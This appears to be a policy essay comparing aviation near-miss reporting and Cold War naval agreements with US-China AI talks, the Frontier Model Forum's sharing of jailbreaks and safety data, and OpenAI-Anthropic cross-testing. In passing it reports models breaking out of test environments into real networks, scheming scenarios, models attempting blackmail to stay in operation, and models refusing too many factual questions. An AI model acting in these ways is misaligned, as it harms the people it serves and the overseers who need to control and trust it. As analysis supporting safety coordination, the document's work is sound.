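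Removing names from reports would also work less well for AI developers. About 45 airlines fly similar aircraft over the same country, so a report of a bad landing could have come from many of them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and if a report describes an ability that only one model has, everyone in the industry will know whose model it was.

The hazards of flying are also better understood than those of AI. CAST could start from a list of common causes of fatal accidents, such as flying into the ground, wind shear and unfinished checklists, because investigators had spent decades examining wreckage. AI developers have no comparable list. They disagree about which behaviour is dangerous, and even when a model does something alarming, they may be unable to find out why. They also cannot wait for the worst outcomes to happen and then learn from the data, as aviation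 did with crashes.

### Near misses as a substitute for accidents

Aviation had to solve a milder form of this last problem. By 2016 commercial accidents had become so rare, and so unlike each other, that the industry could no longer learn enough from them, according to the FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016). The FAA turned to flight data and voluntary reports to learn from events that had not ended in disaster.

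AI developers could also pool safety records, because they now have plenty of near misses. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Developers can also log every command an AI agent gives, which is a fuller record than most flight recorders provide. A shortage of data is therefore no longer a good reason to reject Lehane's comparison.

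But it is harder to tell what accident an AI near miss could have become. When two aircraft pass 200 feet apart, everyone knows that they almost collided and roughly what would have caused it. If a model breaks into the wrong network during a test, the result might have been a catastrophe or only an expensive lawsuit. Which was more likely depends on why the model did it and what it would have done next, and developers may disagree about both.

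As well as the incidents, developers would have to share how often their agents do a given kind of work, so that an incident rate could be calculated. Their competitors would very much want that information. The 15,214 encounters near Washington are informative partly because the NTSB could compare them with 944,179 flights, which gives a rate of 1.6 per cent. A convener could collect the developers' figures and publish only the combined rate, but with three members, any two could pool their own figures and work out the third's.

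Rival AI developers could agree on a definition of a near miss without giving away secrets. The FAA collected reports and radar data for years without a standard definition of a close encounter, and the NTSB recommended writing one after the collision.

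## Rival governments: agreed signals at sea and talks on AI

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on which manoeuvres were dangerous, though each still had plans to sink the other's ships. No regulator oversaw them and no convener held their records. Their Incidents at Sea agreement is therefore a harder test of coordination between rivals than the airline programme. It is also an obvious precedent for the alert channel on AI that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

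### What the two navies agreed

In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies followed each other closely, both to gather intelligence and to get in the way. A captain might cut across the path of an aircraft carrier while it was launching planes, or point his guns at a ship he did not intend to attack. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on two successive days.

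The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides then reached agreement in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to the negotiators, who were naval staff having a practical discussion away from political attention. The Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972, during a visit by President Nixon.

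The agreement requires ships to keep out of the other side's formations. A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and they may not shine searchlights at the bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop things near them. Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any planned activity that could endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973 the two sides added a promise not to simulate attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships.

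The rules left most of the rivalry unchanged. They did not limit the size of either fleet or stop either side from spying. Soviet negotiators wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the Americans agreed only to study the idea. A fixed distance would have been easier to check, but it would have restricted surveillance.

### Signals, attachés and yearly reviews

Merchant ships already had an international code of signals. The two navies added a table of special signals for things merchant ships do not do. A captain could signal that he was about to submerge, launch aircraft or practise gunnery, or say on which side he meant to pass. The other captain could understand the signal without speaking his language or knowing why he was there.

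These signals gave the captains compatible models. One might think of the encounter as lawful surveillance and the other as harassment, but both knew that the carrier was about to launch aircraft and would hold its course. Members of an expert team can often predict such moves without talking. The captains did not train together or trust each other, but a short message let them make the same kind of prediction.

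A captain also had good reason to believe such a message. The two captains want almost the same thing when settling who passes on which side, so even a message that is easy to fake can be credible. A false signal is also quickly exposed, because a ship that signals a turn to port and then turns to starboard does so in full view.

Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) describes how this worked in April 1980, after the United States sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times in eight days, and navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's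 review, which was due in Moscow in May. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier, and some Pentagon officials already had doubts about the meeting.

The annual review, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among the agreement's provisions, is the closest thing here to a team's debrief. Officers from both navies discussed the year's incidents and how well the rules had worked. Nobody had authority over both delegations, but each navy had a commander who could order his own captains to follow the rules, and this served much of the purpose of a common leader in a team.

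Other NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey, later signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

### Fewer incidents, and a test in 1973

American counts of serious incidents, the figures usually cited, fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. These counts come from only one side, and what an officer reports as serious can change over time. It is harder to attribute the fall to better relations rather than the agreement, because relations in 1983 were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

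A sharper test came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The two superpowers supplied opposite sides and reinforced their fleets in the Mediterranean. By the end of the month about 95 Soviet ships and 60 American ones were there, often within sight of each other. On 25 October the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces, after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to the region without the United States.

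The fleets did not collide or open fire. Worth Bagley, the American admiral in charge of naval forces in Europe, later described the Soviet ships' behaviour as restrained. Yet Soviet crews also rehearsed attacks using the actual American carriers as targets, which seems to conflict with the rule against simulated attacks. The agreement seems to have helped captains avoid an accident while both fleets prepared for battle. It was not the only reason for restraint, since neither government wanted a junior officer to start a war.

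A much broader agreement, signed by Nixon and Brezhnev in June 1973, did worse in the same crisis. It committed them to consult urgently whenever there was a risk of nuclear war. The Soviet leadership learned a few days in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but did not warn Washington. Nobody in Washington could see what Brezhnev knew, whereas a captain could tell within minutes whether the ship opposite was following the rules at sea.

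### The Black Sea collisions

On 12 February 1988 the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The law of the sea gives foreign ships a right of "innocent passage", which lets them cross another country's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. The United States held that warships had this right without asking permission. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships innocent passage only on certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. A Soviet crew warned the Americans by radio that it had orders to strike their ships, and Soviet ships then bumped both.

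The signals had worked, since each captain understood what the other was about to do. The two governments disagreed about who had the right to be there, and understanding each other's intentions better could not settle that. The 1972 agreement didn't settle it either, because it covered the high seas and the dispute was over coastal waters.

The two governments needed a second common text to deal with the problem. In September 1989 they published a joint interpretation of the law, under which warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice. The Americans also indicated that they did not plan to exercise that right again in the Black Sea, where the Soviets objected to it most.

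Throughout these years the navies shared an understanding of certain signals and dangerous manoeuvres, but they never had common aims or told each other their war plans. The shared understanding was enough to keep ships apart when both sides wanted to avoid a collision, but in 1988 the Soviet captains collided on purpose.

### Nuclear learning

Governments can also come to understand a danger in similar ways over decades. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, argued that this had happened to the United States and the Soviet Union, though unevenly. Political scientists use "regime" to mean the rules and expectations that limit what states do on some subject. Nye thought that no regime covered the whole American-Soviet security relationship, but that rules had a real effect in parts of it. He identified five areas of the nuclear relationship in which the two sides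 had learned to different degrees.

The table uses his five areas to show what the governments had agreed by the late 1980s and what they were still arguing about.

| Area | What the two governments agreed | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | A joint statement in 1985 that nobody can win a nuclear war | Both still planned how to fight one |
| Control problems | A hotline (1963) and a duty to report nuclear accidents (1971) | How far to reveal their own systems of command |
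| Proliferation | A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons (1968) | How hard to press friendly countries |
| Arms race stability | A treaty limiting missile defences (1972) | Whether it allowed the American programme announced in 1983 |
| Deterrent force structure | Ceilings on some kinds of weapon | Which weapons make a surprise attack tempting |

In these cases, the two countries agreed most easily when both faced the same danger from accidents or third countries, and had the most difficulty agreeing about the weapons they would use on each other. In the invented ratings example, developers A and B similarly agreed about the technology but not about each other's conduct.

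One objection is that the two sides may have learned the same terms but understood them differently. American and Soviet negotiators both spoke of "strategic stability", roughly a situation in which neither country is tempted to strike first. The preamble to their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons calls it an interest of both. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each side had its own vision of stability and used it to justify the arms control proposals that suited it, so the phrase was not the common basis for cooperation it appears to be. A survey that asked both delegations whether they supported strategic stability would have found agreement despite this difference.

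Sceptics can also explain the treaties without assuming that governments learned anything. A government that is behind in missile defence has an obvious reason to sign a treaty limiting it, whatever its officials have come to believe. And when a country does change its position, the reason may be that new officials have replaced the old ones, in which case a lesson can be lost when the officials who hold it leave. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002, but it is hard to tell whether an earlier lesson had been lost or the country no longer needed the deal.

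### American and Chinese talks on AI

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. The leaders' statement did not create a communication channel or a way to check compliance.

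Talks on AI safety resumed in 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round at their summit in Beijing in May. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed supported the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to talk, but it also gives China a reason to say little, because in a mixed-motive situation, information that improves one side's cross-understanding can be information the other side wants to keep secret.

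On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Export controls on AI chips were not up for negotiation, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The naval staffs had kept their talks similarly narrow, but the AI talks were less sheltered from politics. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the first session as part of a round of trade consultations, and Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) mentions American accusations that China had stolen AI technology.

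During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

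The two governments announced all this in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government evidently kept using its own. This probably does little harm, since both sides know the two terms refer to the same technology. The word "incidents" could cause more trouble, because it appears in both texts and neither defines it.

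In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1972 agreement had named the attachés as its channel, and its rules defined the conduct they could complain about.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods could help as the special signals did, if they let both governments interpret a result the same way.

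Trump and Xi differed on how to handle AI when they met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

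Bessent nevertheless announced an agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, then says that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The second promise is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a battle that a general had ordered. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

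Researchers and former officials also talk unofficially. Some discussed the new dialogue at the Brookings Institution in Washington in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Scientists have been more specific than governments about what they fear. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers signed a list of "red lines" for AI, which included systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Such a list could help define an incident, but its signatories can't commit their governments to it.

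### A line is not a habit

The United States and China have had channels before, but those channels have a poor record in a crisis. In 1998 the two countries signed an agreement to consult on military safety at sea. It set up meetings but had no detailed rules or signals like those of 1972. Three years later an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Each government blamed the other, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

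The two defence ministries have had a telephone line since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his counterpart's call, although the line was working. China may have seen little to gain from talking then, or may have meant its refusal as a protest.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for the two governments to make a habit of talking. The naval agreement supports this. American and Soviet officers met to discuss small incidents, so they knew each other and had a procedure before a large one happened. The new AI channel will probably depend on similar habits, such as regular test messages and a fixed yearly meeting that goes ahead even when relations are bad.

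### The Qiushi essay

China's leaders may be moving closer to some Western researchers' view of the danger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

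Party officials read the journal for guidance, so its warning is harder to dismiss as a message for foreigners than a line in a summit statement would be. The warning is reasonable evidence that the idea of losing control over AI is now respectable in Beijing.

The essay is weaker evidence that the two governments have converged. China's best models are some months behind the American ones, so China would gain if everyone took the danger seriously and the United States slowed down. A sincere warning would look much the same as a self-interested one, as it did when developer A warned developer B. The essay also doesn't commit any Chinese company to a limit. Even if both governments believe an intelligence explosion is possible, they could stop together, or each could conclude that it has to get there first.

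Better evidence would be a change in conduct that requires China to give something up, such as delaying a model because of a test result and letting foreigners see the result.

### Acts that nobody else can see

At sea, each side could see both the signal and the act it referred to. Much of what governments fear from AI, however, would happen inside a data centre. Satellites can find the building and estimate its power use, but they can't show what its computers are doing. How much a message from the other government could add depends on the kind of event.

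| Event | What the other government can see | What a message could add |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into the other country's networks | The break-in, but not whether anyone ordered it | That it was an accident, and how to stop it |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Nothing, until it acts outside the data centre | An early warning |
| A developer trains a far more capable model | The building and its power supply | A claim about how capable the model is |
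| A military AI system chooses a target on its own | The strike, but not who or what decided | A claim that a human decided |

The channel should be most useful in the first case. If one of the American models that broke out of their tests in 2026 had entered a Chinese bank's computers, officials in Beijing might well have taken it for an attack. A quick message that the model was American and that nobody had sent it could have prevented a dangerous response.

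But a real attacker would send the same message. The sender would have to back it up by doing something an attacker would not want to do, such as handing over the agent's logs or shutting the agent down while the victim watches. The Chinese side could then check the claim against activity on its own network, much as a captain could watch the other ship turn.

American and Soviet negotiators found a way to write rules about acts that are hard to see. Their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities (United Nations, 1990) defines interference with command and control networks by its effects, as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control armed forces. The United States and China could define an AI incident in the same way. For example, they could agree to report any case in which an AI agent enters a network in the other country without the network owner's permission.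 Neither would have to reveal anything about how the model works.

A definition of this kind doesn't help while a dangerous model is still inside the data centre. The nearest precedent is the Chernobyl disaster. A Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government disclosed nothing until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A government tempted to hide an accident knows that its neighbours can detect the radiation. A model that has escaped its developer's control gives off no comparable signal, and it might be trying to avoid detection.

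Silence on the AI channel would be hard to interpret. It could mean that there had been no incident, that a government had decided to hide one, or that the government didn't know about it. A Soviet captain reported to an admiral, but US officials would often have to learn about an AI incident from a private company.

A voluntary message about training more capable models is even less useful, because the sender has strong reasons to mislead. Governments would need inspectors, or hardware that records how chips are used, but the September announcements provide only for talks and messages.

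The promise to keep humans in military decisions is the hardest to check, because a strike looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. The promise may still hold if neither government wants its own machines to start a war, since each would then have a reason to keep it without knowing whether the other did.

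## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, the six American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, signed an agreement to exchange safety information and listed what they would warn each other about. This was eighteen months before the American and Chinese governments announced their AI channel.

The Forum convenes the parties to the agreement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund it and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

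### What members may share

The Forum set out three categories of information in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The last column of the table is an inference about what members risk by sharing.

| Category | Some of the Forum's examples | What a sender might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | A weakness in its own model |
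| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an attack | That someone has attacked it |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models acting on their own | How far its newest model has got |

If the inference is right, members should be quickest to share threats and slowest to share capabilities of concern. A member that reports a new dangerous capability also reveals its own progress, which is the problem developer A faced when it wanted to warn B. The Forum's announcement first calls this category "capability advances", which could mean any progress, and then narrows it to capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

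Sharing is voluntary. The Forum and the companies' lawyers spent about a year defining the scope and setting up legal protections. In the meantime, the Forum took the simpler step of alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If developer A reports a jailbreak, developer B may train its own model to resist it, but B's sales staff may not demonstrate it to A's customers.

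That rule is easy for B's sales staff to follow but harder for its engineers, who can't forget what the jailbreak taught them about A's model. The Forum has not published the agreement, and its list of uses mentions no audit or penalty. The Forum does say that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

### Who does not belong

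To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models. The Forum defines these fairly generously, as general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. An early version of its criteria, *Membership*, also required a company to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier AI, show that its safety reviews could delay or stop a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

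These conditions help members trust each other. They also tend to keep out the developers that would gain most from a warning, because a company with weak safety reviews can't qualify. SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. Governments and independent researchers receive what the Forum publishes but are not part of the members' exchange.

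In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. By September, its *Publications* page listed no new member and no result from such a trial.

### What the members exchanged

The February announcement came in the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the fullest public account of how the agreement has been used. The Forum said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a researcher or from someone planning an attack. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements across the member companies, though it named none.

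Outsiders cannot tell from this how many warnings the members sent, which members sent them, how fast the warnings arrived or whether they stopped an attack. The airline programme is also confidential, but the FAA could say how many safety measures came from it.

The Forum says members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, which would include capabilities of concern, but all its examples are about weaknesses and defences. It is unclear whether any member has warned the others about something alarming in an unreleased model.

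### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, although people often use "information sharing" for everything a company does after something goes wrong. The distinction matters when, as in one of the test accidents of 2026, a model that should be working in a simulation gets onto the internet and breaks into a real company's network.

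Incident response covers the developer's immediate actions, such as stopping the model, cutting the simulation's internet connection and finding out what the model accessed. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body, usually because the law requires it for events of that severity. Information sharing would mean telling the other developers how the simulation got connected to the internet, so that they can check their own simulations.

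The Frontier Model Forum handles only information sharing. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It also wants governments to ensure that a company doesn't trigger a duty to report just by telling its peers about a problem. Otherwise, it argues, companies will rationally share less. The FAA made much the same argument for keeping its inspectors away from airlines' confidential data.

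The Forum thinks companies should generally report near misses through the voluntary channel. Six companies could then know about a near miss that no government has heard of. This is tolerable if the companies act on what they learn, but the agreement doesn't oblige them to. The Forum also recommends defining reportable incidents narrowly and giving companies enough time to analyse them before reporting. Both recommendations are sensible, since too many trivial or premature reports would hide the serious ones, though both also suit the companies that would have to report.

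### A common competitor

The best-known use of the channel concerns Chinese companies. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers, which gives the new model much of the original's ability at a lower cost. Developers routinely distill their own models. The Forum calls distillation adversarial when someone does it covertly or against the original developer's terms.

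The report's sources are unnamed people familiar with the matter. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, says the companies announced the collaboration and that Chinese copying has "begun to turn foes into friends". Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) more soberly calls the collaboration unusual.

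The Forum had already argued in *Adversarial Distillation*, published in February, that copying models is a safety risk because a copy can have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. In June the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that foreign governments could use such models against the United States, and that criminals could misuse any copies that their makers release openly (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

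This is a real danger, but the companies' commercial interest is equally clear. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who aren't trying to build a commercial competitor.

Copying also gives rivals an unusually good reason to help each other. If a Chinese company copies Google's model and sells the copy cheaply, OpenAI loses customers too, so OpenAI gains by helping Google stop it. OpenAI has less reason to help Google stop a jailbreak, because some of Google's worried customers may move to OpenAI.

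Pooling information should also help companies detect copying. The Forum points out that every common method of copying has innocent uses. A customer who asks one model for thousands of worked solutions in mathematics might be building a tutoring service. That explanation becomes less likely if the same customer makes the same requests of three companies' models through accounts in different names, but no company can see this pattern alone.

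Members' incentives suggest that they share most readily against a common outside competitor, but no public evidence confirms this, because the Forum publishes no figures for comparing one kind of warning with another. Before Bloomberg's report, members had also been exchanging jailbreaks, which helps them against other outsiders, namely the criminals and spies who would use them. Members may share readily less because the outsider is a competitor than because none of them has to delay a model or give up a sale to stop it.

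A harder test would be a member reporting that its own unreleased model had a dangerous capability and the others then holding back similar models, but no such case is public.

A common opponent may also have some of the same effect as a common goal. In Swaab and colleagues' experiments, negotiators who felt like one group developed more shared cognition, and three American companies defending themselves against Chinese copying may come to feel like one group too. But Chinese developers can hardly join an exchange partly directed at them, although their models will have some of the same flaws.

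### What stays outside the agreement

The categories leave out how members train their models, when they plan to release them, how much computing power they have on order and what they would do if a competitor pulled ahead. Antitrust law and commercial secrecy are two reasons to avoid some of these subjects.

Members also withhold some of their safety test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a three-level scheme for results from tests on biological dangers. Developers would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. Rivals can evidently agree on what to withhold as well as what to share. They withhold results partly for safety, since a detailed result might help someone build a weapon.

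The Forum's categories cover the technical matters that A and B already agreed on in the invented ratings. Even if A sent B every jailbreak it found, B would still see A's announced delay as an attempt to hide a surprise launch.

The categories also don't cover messages like the naval captains' signals, such as a notice that a member has paused a training run or is about to release a model. In a race, such a message would be valuable and easy to fake.

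### Mostly warnings, with a common scale on the way

The agreement looks most like an exchange of warnings. A member that finds a jailbreak tells the others, which then fix any of their own models that have the same weakness. This can work well even if the members see AI risk differently and know little about each other's expertise.

The agreement provides a little transactive memory. The Forum brings together the teams that work on a given danger, and it has held working groups on biological risk about every two months, so an engineer at Microsoft may know whom to ask at Anthropic. But transactive memory also requires that the person asked will normally answer. Under the agreement, answering is voluntary and may need a lawyer's approval.

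The members may also be forming a shared mental model of the dangers. The Frontier Model Forum noted in February 2026 that every member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. This is rather weak evidence, because the companies could still disagree about which attack to worry about first.

In November, the Forum took a step towards settling such disagreements by publishing *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the scale security staff use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic had already published what it called an early draft of its own scale, developed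 with partners in its cybersecurity programme, when it put its model Claude Fable 5 back on sale.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon researchers allegedly found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and write code to exploit them, and that the US government responded with export controls. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but whether Amazon used the Forum's channel is not public. If a flaw that one member finds can cost another its foreign sales, members have good reason to want a common scale for rating its severity.

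The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Team researchers would call these properties similarity and accuracy. If the Forum publishes the results company by company, they will be the closest thing yet to a measurement of a shared mental model among rival developers. Even high agreement would show only that the companies judge jailbreaks alike. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The announcement quotes praise from officials at five members but none from Meta, though this may mean very little.

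### Whether confidential sharing shows anything

The Forum argues that companies will be candid only in private, because sharing depends on trust and members will stop if they expect it to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. It also argues that a narrow scope brings in the engineers who can act on the information and spares them a mass of reports they can't use. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions.

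Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. He was speaking about the industry in general, but the objection applies directly to the Forum's agreement. The Forum could have made the same public statements whether the agreement prevented several attacks or served mainly as good publicity. Its 2025 annual report lists six board members, all from member companies and most of them policy executives. Its revenue that year was $3 million, a very small sum for companies of this size.

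I think the critics are right about the evidence, even if the exchange works well. Confidentiality protects the content of a warning, but the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how long they took to arrive and how many led to a fix. With six members, these totals would reveal little about any one of them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, as The Information first reported. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The Forum's agreement does none of these things. The new body would be modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies haven't said what it could do to a member that ignored it.

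An outside test gives a rough idea of how far good defences have spread. The research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and published the results in July 2026 as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but FAR.AI broke SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use.

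Google had belonged to the exchange for sixteen months by then. Gemini 3.1 is older than the two models whose safeguards held, which may explain part of the gap. Google may also have known about the better defences and decided against them, since safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless requests. It was similarly unclear why Chen's card players refused a swap. The Forum's confidential records probably contain the answer for Google.

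## Developers' tests of each other's models and the role of outside testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two members of the Forum, also ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models. An alignment test checks whether a model does what people want, including when it has a chance to cheat or cause harm. The companies published their results together in August.

### What each company tested

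OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI used the Claude models through the same public interface as any customer (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some safeguards that operated outside its models and would have interrupted the other's tests. Neither had to show the other an unreleased model or explain its training methods.

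OpenAI tested whether the models obeyed their operator when a user pushed them to break the rules, how well they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made up facts and whether they schemed. For scheming, it used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research, an independent testing group, and ran each one 100 times. In one scenario, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that using the tool would produce a much better result.

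According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations and used agents based on Claude to generate thousands of them. Anthropic also built fictional workplaces in which a model could choose to blackmail someone or leak documents. It found no model egregiously misaligned, but every model, including its own, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

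The two sets of tests overlap enough to compare some results.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or harmful acts | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering | o3 did better than Opus 4 on most measures |
| Help with misuse | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models resisted jailbreaks well; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
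| Refusals | Claude models declined up to 70% of factual questions | o3 refused wrongly most often, in about 4% of extreme cases; Sonnet 4 did so in under 1% |

### One model, two grades

The companies agreed fairly well about deceptive acts. Both rated o3 above Opus 4, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that result.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most clearly about o4-mini. It did well in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but Anthropic put it among the models most likely to help with harmful plans. OpenAI had disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, while Anthropic watched how models responded to a simulated customer over a whole conversation. A model that refuses disguised requests can still comply too readily with direct ones. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies had found o4-mini resistant to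 jailbreaks, which hides this disagreement.

Each company found that the other's models refused too much. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models look anything up. It prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, but it thought the Claude models refused so often that they became less useful. In one of its two factual tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the Claude models answered less often but were no more reliable when they did. Anthropic counted refusals in extreme scenarios, where o3 was the more cautious model. These results don't contradict each other, but someone who read only one report would get the wrong idea of which company's models refuse more.

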